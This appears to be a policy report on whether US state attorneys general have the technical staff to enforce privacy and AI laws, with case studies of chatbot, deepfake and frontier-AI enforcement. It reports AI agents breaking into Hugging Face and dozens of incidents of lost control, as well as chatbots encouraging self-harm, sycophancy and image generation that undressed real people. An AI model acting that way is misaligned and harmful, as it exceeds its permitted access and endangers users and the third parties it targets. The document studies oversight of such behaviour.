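Oregon's Department of Justice received money for five people to enforce the state's privacy law. Hilton (2026), in *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (OCPA)*, told legislators that the office had filled all five positions by August 2025, with three lawyers, a privacy analyst and one technologist. Between July 2024 and December 2025 the office received more than 300 privacy complaints and opened and closed more than 70 matters. It focused on "facial violations", which presumably means violations that anyone can see on a company's website. A lawyer can find most of those without a technologist's help, but the technologist should matter more from 2026, when companies lost their right to take 30 days to fix a problem and the office planned more robust enforcement.

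Minnesota's hiring was less technical than its place on Bloomberg Government's list suggests. *Consumer Protection and Data Privacy* (Canaday, Whitney and colleagues, 2026) puts the state's privacy team at six lawyers and one investigator. In a job posting titled *Investigator* (2025), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office advertised a role covering privacy, cybersecurity and emerging technologies. The office asked for intermediate skill with Microsoft Office but no technical degree, and treated knowledge of cybersecurity as a bonus. The person who got the job may still know a lot about software.

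*Technologist* (2025), a job posting from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, had stricter requirements. Applicants needed eight years of experience in fields such as software engineering or security, or a relevant degree and four years of experience. The deadline was 4 April 2025, and the office was still recruiting in July. Utah advertised a similar post a year later. Utah Attorney General's Office (2026) describes a new role focused mainly on data privacy and cybersecurity, with AI as one of many subjects the technologist should learn.

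| State | Post | Pay | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Technologist | Research Analyst 4 grade | Privacy law |
| Minnesota | Investigator | $52,492 to $99,576 | Privacy, cybersecurity, emerging technology |
| Colorado | Technologist | $103,560 to $142,728 | Privacy, consumer credit, antitrust |
| Utah | Technologist and investigator | Mid-level | Privacy and cybersecurity |

Other offices have focused on hiring lawyers. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Office of the Attorney General FY 2026 Budget* (2025) includes a $181,000 request to create a "Big Tech" assistant attorney general. Massachusetts has a Privacy and Responsible Technology Division whose work includes AI, and the vacancy advertised in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assistant Attorney General* (2026) is for a litigator. Maryland's AG advertised a job with AI in the title, but it is in the office's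 Performance and Innovation Division, so it probably concerns the office's own use of AI.

### Virginia's study of its own office

Virginia's AG has about 585 full-time staff. In November 2025 the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, examined whether they could enforce laws on new technology. JCOTS's *Government Organizational Structure* (2025) found that several of the office's 27 sections deal with technology, but none does so exclusively:

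- a computer crimes section, with three lawyers and three other staff
- a section of six lawyers who advise state agencies on buying technology
- a consumer privacy unit, with two lawyers and two other staff

The four people in the privacy unit are responsible for pursuing large technology companies under consumer law. The office's key priorities were violent crime, opioids and protecting older people, not technology. The office openly acknowledged this and supported the idea of expanding.

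Some of the obstacles it described have nothing to do with staffing, so hiring a technologist would not remove them. Courts often dismiss its cases early under Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Companies' terms and conditions often send disputes to courts in places like California. Virginia's privacy law gives a company 30 days to fix a violation, and if it does, the AG can't sue.

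JCOTS recommended a dedicated technology unit of 11 people, costing $1,247,479 a year. It would have five lawyers, two investigators, a paralegal, a legal secretary, someone to resolve disputes and one technologist. The technologist would earn $110,000, near the bottom of Colorado's range, and the post would take up about 12% of the unit's budget. That one person would advise on cybersecurity, privacy, AI, machine learning and any other subject that arose. JCOTS also wanted the lawyers to have practiced in technology, which would help, but it acknowledged that such lawyers are scarce.

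The bill that followed was much weaker. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1250* (2026) would have had the AG set up a program to sort complaints about new technology and coordinate with other agencies, "subject to available resources". The program would have had no regulatory powers of its own and would have used existing money as far as practicable. Legislators could have built an enforcement unit on it if they ever funded one.

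The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) estimated that the AG might need up to seven people and about $1 million a year to carry out HB 1250. The AG's office expected the program to require "extensive and new expertise on emerging technologies", yet all seven positions were for lawyers or privacy specialists. The department published the estimate on 11 February. The bill died in the House Appropriations Committee a week later, according to LegiList's *HB 1250* (2026). Cost is the most likely reason, though the committee may have had others.

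Virginia did find money for its AG that year. *Attorney General Jones Applauds Resources for Attorney General's Office* (2026), published by the office in June, reports more than $15 million in new funding over two years, including positions to enforce new laws on vapes and the gun industry. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) sets aside about $3.5 million a year, almost three times the cost of the technology unit, to raise lawyers' pay because of "high turnover and vacancies". An office that struggles to keep its lawyers has an obvious reason to address that before funding a technology unit.

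The office also could not easily save up for the unit by winning cases. It can put penalties and recovered costs into a revolving fund, but the *Budget Bill* sends any year-end balance above $1.25 million, almost exactly one year of the unit's budget, to the state's general fund.

The legislature also ordered another study. According to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills*, a new law requires JCOTS to evaluate frameworks for independent organizations that would assess AI models, and to report by 1 November 2026. Virginia may therefore turn to outside verifiers, as California has, before its AG has anyone who can check the verifiers' work.

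### What a technologist does in a case

*Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a guide published at Georgetown, recommends that lawyers bring in a technologist from the start rather than waiting to hire one as a witness before trial. Its four authors held senior technology posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the US Department of Justice. The guide covers tasks from before an investigation through to the settlement, and the Colorado and Utah postings list many of them.

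The invented developer claims "no serious cyber risk" in its system card after 40 failed break-in attempts. Before the office opens an investigation, a technologist can read the card and say whether the claim is worth pursuing. They might notice that the developer doesn't specify which version of the model it tested, or how long each attempt lasted.

The technologist then helps write the civil investigative demand (CID). A lawyer might ask for "all documents about cyber testing" and receive 100,000 pages. A technologist would ask for the log of every attempt, the model's version number, the tools it could use and any attempts the company left out of its results. Hilton told Bloomberg Government that an expert can also say whether a request is technically feasible. Companies may welcome precise questions. Ron De Jesus, an executive at a compliance vendor, said they would be easier to answer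 than vague ones.

When the logs arrive, somebody has to check that they are complete. Suppose they are numbered 1 to 63, but the company reported 40 attempts. A technologist can write a short program to find the missing 23 and compare the dates with the model's release. The company may have a good explanation, such as a network failure, but the lawyers can't ask for it until they know about the gap. Colorado prefers candidates who can use programming languages such as Python and SQL to examine large data sets, which is the right skill for this task.

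The technologist also explains the findings to the lawyers and helps them work out what they can prove. If the case goes to trial, the office may still want an outside expert to testify, because the other side would attack a witness who had helped build the case.

Finally, technologists can help write settlement terms. A settlement that requires "adequate testing" would leave the office arguing about what "adequate" means for years. A technologist could propose requiring at least 200 attempts on the version the company plans to release, with all logs kept for five years. If the attempts were independent and none succeeded, the office could be about 95% confident that the success rate on those tasks was below 1.5%, compared with about 7% after 40 attempts. That result still wouldn't prove that the tasks were hard enough, but an investigator could easily check whether the company had complied.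 Michele Lucan, who runs the privacy section of the Connecticut AG's office, told Bloomberg Government that her office was "getting there on a few cases" in using technologists to shape settlements.

### Free and low-cost help

Nguyen and colleagues suggest several ways for an office that employs no technologist to get help. If the state has a digital service, the office can turn to its engineers, who build and improve government services. It can bring in experts from universities, civil society or other agencies through staff loans, consulting agreements or gifts of services. It can ask U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan group that helps governments for free, to take on a project. It can also contact academics who already study the subject and may be willing to add the office's questions to their research.

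These are good ideas for ordinary consumer protection. The guide's example, a project to track online scams aimed at older people, needs no company secrets. But a frontier AI investigation might involve unreleased test results, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, or transcripts in which a model explains how to make a pathogen. The office can't share this material informally with an outside professor.

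A temporary appointment looks like the best choice for confidential evidence. An academic who joins the office for six months can work on its computers, under its confidentiality rules, and disclose any financial interests first. The digital service is the next best choice, since its engineers already work for the state and could search logs for gaps, though few of them are likely to have tested a frontier model. Independent academics are more useful before the office has any confidential evidence, because they can study the public version of a model and publish what they find. A volunteer project could help sort complaints.

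State law may restrict whom an office can borrow. Virginia's budget limits who may perform the AG's "legal services", mostly to the office's own employees, staff of other Virginia agencies or the federal government, and some law students and recent graduates. If the office has authority to engage anybody else for legal work, the *Budget Bill* requires an arm's-length contract for money. A lawyer on loan from a university or an AI safety group would be performing legal services, but a borrowed engineer who reads logs probably wouldn't be.

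### What the states share

In April 2025 the AGs of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon founded the Consortium of Privacy Regulators with the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later (Constangy, *Two more states join Consortium of Privacy Regulators*), and Vermont followed in August 2026 (CalPrivacy, *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators*, 2026).

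The members signed a memorandum of understanding whose goals include regular meetings and discussions of legal developments and shared priorities, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues* (2025) and Skadden's *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement* (2025). Regulators told a conference that month that the Consortium formalized work they were already doing together. Bloomberg Government reported that they would share staff as well as information. If they do, Vermont could in principle borrow Oregon's technologist, or one of those California plans to hire. But each office has one or two such people at most. The agreement is also about privacy laws, so the members would have to decide whether it covered a case about a model's cyber capabilities.

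No well-known case shows one state's technologist changing the result for another state. The best examples of technologists making a difference come from a single agency, CalPrivacy. Its early cases relied on reading companies' privacy policies, but in its actions against the carmaker Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, its lawyers and technologists examined how the companies' systems handled privacy requests. Michael Macko, who leads the agency's enforcement, credits the mix of lawyers and technologists for that level of detail. He has an interest in praising his own team, but investigators can't tell from a policy alone whether a company's opt-out button works.

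Shared technical staff may have helped in cases that nobody has described publicly, since settlements rarely name the engineer who found the problem. The work that states are publicly known to share in multistate investigations is mostly legal, as in the eight October suits against OpenAI. Some AGs also belong to a multistate AI task force. States could come to share more technical work, since Utah expects its new technologist to join cases with other states and perhaps serve on task forces or working groups.

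Joint work also has drawbacks. Virginia's office told JCOTS that differences between states' laws can slow multistate investigations. Confidentiality rules are likely to be one of those differences. If a company gives its test logs to Oregon under a CID, it may object when Oregon passes them to a state with looser public records rules. The offices would need to settle how they will share such records before an investigation starts, or ask the company to consent.

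The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) mostly offers training and information. NAAG's job notice *Consumer Protection Counsel (Counsel)* lists training, research and office support among the services of its consumer center. In August 2026 NAAG sent AG offices an AI newsletter about how chatbots are changing law firms and about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree too readily with users. The newsletter's summary of a Stanford study that tested 11 models could help a lawyer who is considering a case about a chatbot that encouraged a user's bad decision, but a lawyer with a set of cyber test logs would need a person to consult.

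A shared team would be affordable. If ten offices each contributed the $146,300 that Virginia's technologist would have cost with benefits, they would have about $1.5 million a year, enough to hire ten such technologists or fund almost three investigations on the scale of METR's work at OpenAI. The offices would have to agree on who employed the team and whose cases it took first, and an AG facing reelection might not want to wait for the other nine offices' cases.

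### Pay, conflicts of interest and skills

Colorado's top salary for a technologist is $142,728. A consultant working full-time at the rates California expects to pay experts would earn that much in four to seven weeks, and AI companies very likely pay their best researchers far more. Still, some people prefer public service. Bloomberg Government found that regulators were recruiting from the federal government and large technology companies. A small office needs only one technologist, but it would have no one to fill the role if that person resigned.

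Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid with frontier AI than with privacy. Many people who know how to test these models have worked for a developer, have taken its research money or hope to work there. A former OpenAI engineer might own shares in the company and have promised to keep its secrets. The AG can require the engineer to sell the shares and stay out of cases about OpenAI, but there are so few frontier developers that staying out of those cases could rule out much of the work. Someone from a university or a bank's security team would have fewer ties to developers but would need to learn more about testing the models.

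Testing a frontier model also takes different skills from checking a privacy claim. To check a privacy claim, a technologist can click "do not sell my data" and watch whether the website still sends the data to an advertiser. Anyone who repeats the test should get much the same answer. A model's failure to break into a network is harder to interpret, and it takes experience with frontier models to tell whether the test was fair.

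The gap is smaller when something has already gone wrong. Utah wants its technologist to find the causes of data breaches and to assess a company's access controls, monitoring and response. An AG would ask about the same things after the Hugging Face break-in. A good security engineer who had never evaluated a model could follow OpenAI's incident tickets, ask why nobody had switched on the monitoring, and judge whether the early July repairs were reasonable. That engineer would need help deciding whether the next model was safe to release, but would know which specialists to ask.

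## Chatbot and deepfake cases: does capacity decide what gets pursued?

The best-known AI cases of 2025 and 2026 concern outputs that ordinary users could see, such as messages from chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves and pictures from an image generator that undressed women in photos. An office can bring such cases with one technologist or none, so a shortage of technical staff might explain why AGs favor them. But an office with many engineers might have chosen the same cases, because child safety matters to voters, the law on these harms is fairly clear, and victims complain.

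### Letters and a subpoena about chatbots

In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 AGs sent a letter warning Meta, OpenAI and other companies about chatbots that had sexual or manipulative conversations with children. The AGs relied on reports of particular conversations, including "romantic role-play" between Meta's chatbots and children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They threatened to hold companies accountable, but the letter couldn't compel them to act. Around the same time, Meta introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teenagers.

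In their September 2025 letter to OpenAI, Bonta and Jennings cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian after long conversations with ChatGPT. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote. They could say this without knowing how the safeguards worked. They demanded that OpenAI ensure safe deployment "proactively and transparently". Because they were still reviewing the company's restructuring, they had more leverage than the 44 AGs. On teenagers' safety, the October agreement requires OpenAI only to continue its existing measures.

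In June 2026 a coalition of 42 AGs subpoenaed OpenAI. The New York AG's office sent the subpoena, and *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* (The Indian Express) reports that Colorado is also involved. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the AGs want documents on advertising, health data, minors and older users. They also asked about OpenAI's "deep learning models" and about sycophancy, so the investigation will require reading at least some technical material. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. The coalition had announced no findings by December 2026.

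### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida's AG opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether ChatGPT had helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. In June the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had knowingly released an unsafe product.

The eight AGs who sued in October could draw on work that families and their lawyers had already done. Iowa's petition cites a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. According to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026), the petition also cites parents who say the chatbot told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe. He died after taking it.

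The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Some also want the company to delete personal data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They allege deception and also a public nuisance, meaning that OpenAI endangered residents' health and safety.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes New Mexico's case against Meta as the template for these suits. New Mexico argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The $942 million total is more than 900 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, though it presumably covers many violations.

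OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects its product's output and that the people harmed were already in crisis. To answer the second argument, the states will need psychiatrists more than computer scientists. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### The investigation of xAI

In December 2025, according to Virginia's AG, Elon Musk's company xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok, a chatbot available through the social network X. People began using it to undress women in photographs, and some of the images appeared to depict children.

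Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok* cites as evidence news reports and one analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing. The analysis, as the office describes it, doesn't establish how many of them were real people who hadn't consented, but it gave the office some idea of the scale without access to xAI's systems.

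Bonta asked victims to file complaints and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. A month later he was still seeking confirmation that the company had complied. He told Reuters that xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. The company had said in January that it was rejecting requests for sexualized images of real people. By December 2026 Bonta had announced neither a lawsuit nor a settlement.

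Virginia and Oregon went further, filing separate but similar consumer-protection suits against several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Both suits rely heavily on investigative reporting, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia also quotes Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's behavior. The prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" didn't necessarily mean a person was underage. Although a system prompt is part of the software, a lawyer can read it because it is written in plain English.

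Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because users could still make sexualized images through a separate app and website. The state wants an injunction, the companies' gains from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each willful violation. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the AI business, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused Grok. The suits were only weeks old in December.

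### A task force with the developers

Some AGs are also trying to agree with the companies on safeguards. In November 2025 the Attorney General Alliance, an association of AGs, launched a task force led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Its members plan to consult experts, coordinate with one another and develop "basic safeguards" for the industry, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

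At the task force's first meeting, on 14 January 2026, Jackson and Brown named three priorities: deepfake pornography, chatbots' effect on children, and large technology companies' responsibility for harmful content. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) also lists privacy, security and election deepfakes among the subjects discussed, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The task force wasn't accusing anybody, so it had no evidence to present. There is no public sign that it has issued any safeguards.

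It could give a small office free access to expertise, but much of it may come from companies that AGs are investigating. Five months after the first meeting, the 42-state coalition subpoenaed OpenAI. A partner company's engineers can explain how age checks work, but an AG shouldn't rely on them to judge whether their employer's are good enough.

### How many cases concern catastrophic risk

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security + AI Enforcement Report* (2026) has the widest count of enforcement. It lists 307 activities in privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 to April 2026, by AGs and specialist regulators such as CalPrivacy. The total includes published guidance and statements of enforcement priorities as well as lawsuits, settlements and investigations, so an advisory that took a week to write may count as much as a three-year lawsuit. The law firm compiled the report partly with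 AI and uses the data to advise companies that face such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize how fast enforcement is growing.

Of the 43 actions in the first four months of 2026, 12 (28%) concerned AI. If the same share applied to all 307 actions, about 86 would concern AI. That is almost certainly too high, because chatbots and image generators weren't in wide use in the early years of the count. The true number is at least 12 and probably a few dozen.

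The firm's key findings include no category for catastrophic risk. No public enforcement action before May 2026 was mainly about the risk that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, so the best estimate is that the firm counted no such cases. The count might be one or two if the firm included the 2025 OpenAI agreements, which concern safety but rest on charity law.

This changed after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which led to a multistate inquiry, the rogue-agent claims in the October suits and California's suit over the tests themselves. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Idaho's complaint refers to a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

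### Why visible outputs are easier to prove

An investigator needs an account, a photograph of a consenting colleague and a few minutes to test whether Grok still undresses people. The investigator can save the resulting picture with the date and the request, and show it to a judge. One such picture would disprove a company's claim that its product always refuses. Virginia also argues that most major AI developers had blocked such images, which an investigator could test by giving other companies' products the same photograph and request.

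A naked picture of a real woman who didn't consent is clearly harmful. Disproving a claim about cyber risk is harder because it takes a safety judgement, and people can still argue about whether the risk is serious even after a successful break-in.

Families can often supply the evidence in chatbot cases, because the conversation may still be on the user's phone or account. An attorney general can then read and understand it without OpenAI's permission or a technologist's help.

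Some parts of these cases are still technical. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one saved conversation doesn't show how often it gives dangerous advice. The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust. To prove this, they will need records of the company's training decisions and someone who understands those decisions. Investigators can't lawfully create sexual images of children to test a safeguard, so they have to work from images that others have reported.

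A state may need a statistician to justify the penalties it seeks. If a court found 10,000 willful violations in Virginia's case, the penalty would be $25 million, but the state would first have to prove that many occurred. The analysis that Bonta cited wouldn't be enough, because a bikini picture isn't necessarily unlawful.

### Four explanations

An understaffed office would find these cases easier whatever its reasons for choosing them. To find out whether staffing affects the choice, we need to know what an office would do differently if it hired technical staff.

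| Explanation | If the office hires technical staff | If it hires nobody |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks technical capacity | It starts cases about tests and safeguards before anyone is hurt | It stays with harms that anyone can see |
| Voters care most about children | It brings more child-safety cases, with better evidence | It brings the same cases, especially before elections |
| The law on these harms is clearer | It changes little | It changes course when legislators pass a clearer law |
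| Identifiable victims complain | It changes little | It takes up a technical subject once there is a victim |

Oregon has a privacy technologist and Virginia isn't known to have hired one, yet the two offices filed similar cases against the same companies on the same day. Virginia evidently didn't need a technologist to bring its case, and having one hasn't led Oregon to challenge a frontier developer's test results. But Oregon hired one person for privacy work, so its experience is weak evidence of what an AI team would do.

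The best evidence that capacity matters comes from privacy enforcement, where CalPrivacy moved from reading companies' policies to examining their systems with the help of technologists. An AI team might change an AG's cases in the same way. But Texas challenged Pieces Technologies' advertised error rate with no known technologist on its team and no publicly identified victim.

California isn't a good test of whether capacity decides what gets pursued. The money for its eight SB 53 positions became available on 1 July 2026, after Bonta had announced his AI program, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks later. An office with more capacity would be likely to bring the suit that followed, but so would one that waits for victims. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names eight of the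 department's lawyers besides Bonta on its first page, and no outside firm. Engineers may have helped them, but a complaint wouldn't normally list engineers.

**Voters.** The timing of the October suits fits this explanation, since the AGs filed them about three weeks before an election in which the Iowa and Kansas attorney general offices were on the ballot. Four of the eight AGs appeared together at the Iowa Capitol, and Kris Kobach of Kansas mentioned his three-and-a-half-hour drive as a sign of the case's importance. Kobach also said that Congress had spent more than a year on the problem without solving it, a reason unrelated to votes.

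Politics explains other cases less well. Virginia and Oregon sued just after the November election, when suing had little electoral benefit. Politics also doesn't explain why the October suits ask for limits on self-improving models, unless voters are worried about those too. Child safety does appeal to both parties. Seven of the eight AGs in the October suits were Republicans, and the AGs of California, Virginia and Oregon are Democrats.

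Clearer law may help explain which cases get pursued, and two California laws that took effect at the start of January 2026 allow a comparison. AB 621 creates liability for making and distributing deepfake pornography. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, reminded Bonta's office that it could use the law, and Bonta announced the xAI investigation about two weeks after the law took effect. KPBS's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* (2026) describes AB 621 as one potential basis for a case. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the other law, SB 53, and Bonta's office has taken no public action on that complaint.

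A lawyer would expect this difference, because undressing somebody in a picture is close to the center of what AB 621 prohibits, while the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ambiguous table in OpenAI's framework. Bonta also chose the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 for the Hugging Face suit, which suggests that his lawyers look for the statute that best fits the facts.

But this explanation is incomplete. Ordinary consumer-protection law prohibits lying about a model's cyber risk, just as it prohibits lying about whether a chatbot is safe for children. AGs could have investigated developers' safety claims under it long before July 2026, but there is no public sign that they did.

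The cases below that AGs took up had identifiable victims. The September 2025 letter followed two deadly incidents, Iowa's petition cites families' lawsuits, and the xAI investigation followed weeks of reports about women and children. The Hugging Face break-in is the most informative case because it was as technical as any subject an AG has faced, and most of the offices that took it up had no known AI specialists. It also had a corporate victim that publicly disclosed the intrusion. By contrast, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had no known victims, and the Midas Project's complaint led to no public case.

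The presence of a victim therefore explains more of what AGs pursued than staffing does. But the two explanations overlap, because victims can provide evidence that investigators would otherwise have to find. Parents can provide the chatbot conversation, and Hugging Face could provide its server records. OpenAI's published account of the break-in saved the states even more work. An office with few technical staff would depend heavily on such help, so these cases can't fully separate the two explanations.

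New York, where scientists will help the state review developers' frameworks, may provide a better test from January 2027. If its new AI unit brings a case over a misleading test result before anyone is harmed, that would be good evidence for the capacity explanation. The other explanations would look stronger if the unit has technologists on staff but still spends its first two years on scams and chatbots.

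### Demands for audits and tests

AGs have also demanded things they can't check. In December 2025 the 42-state coalition wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers, warning that they could be held accountable for their products' outputs. It asked for independent audits, safety tests before release and procedures for reporting harmful outputs. Few state laws required any of these measures. The eight October suits seek limits on self-improving models, and California wants secure testing environments. Both would be even harder to check.

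These are counterexamples to the simplest version of the capacity explanation, that an office with no engineers would avoid technical subjects. However, an AG needs few resources to request an audit and more to review it.

No AG has announced a check of whether the companies did what the December letter asked, though the June subpoena may turn out to be one, since it covers sycophancy and OpenAI's policies. In the xAI case, by contrast, anyone with an account could test the new restrictions. Bonta said within weeks that paying subscribers could still make sexualized images, and Virginia alleges that users could get around the restrictions through the separate app.

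Some of the coalition's technical demands would be cheap to check too. To measure sycophancy, an expert could send several hundred prepared questions to a public chatbot and have two people score the answers separately. At the rates California expects to pay, 40 hours of the expert's time would cost $20,000 to $40,000. If 42 states split the bill, each would pay less than $1,000, so if nobody has run such a test, a shortage of money can't be the reason.

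To investigate tests run inside a company, an AG first has to get the company's records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Bonta also called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and others may have been worse than anyone outside the company knows.

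More engineers might have helped Bonta's lawyers describe the missing logs precisely enough for a judge to order OpenAI to produce them. The engineers couldn't have analyzed the logs until OpenAI handed them over.
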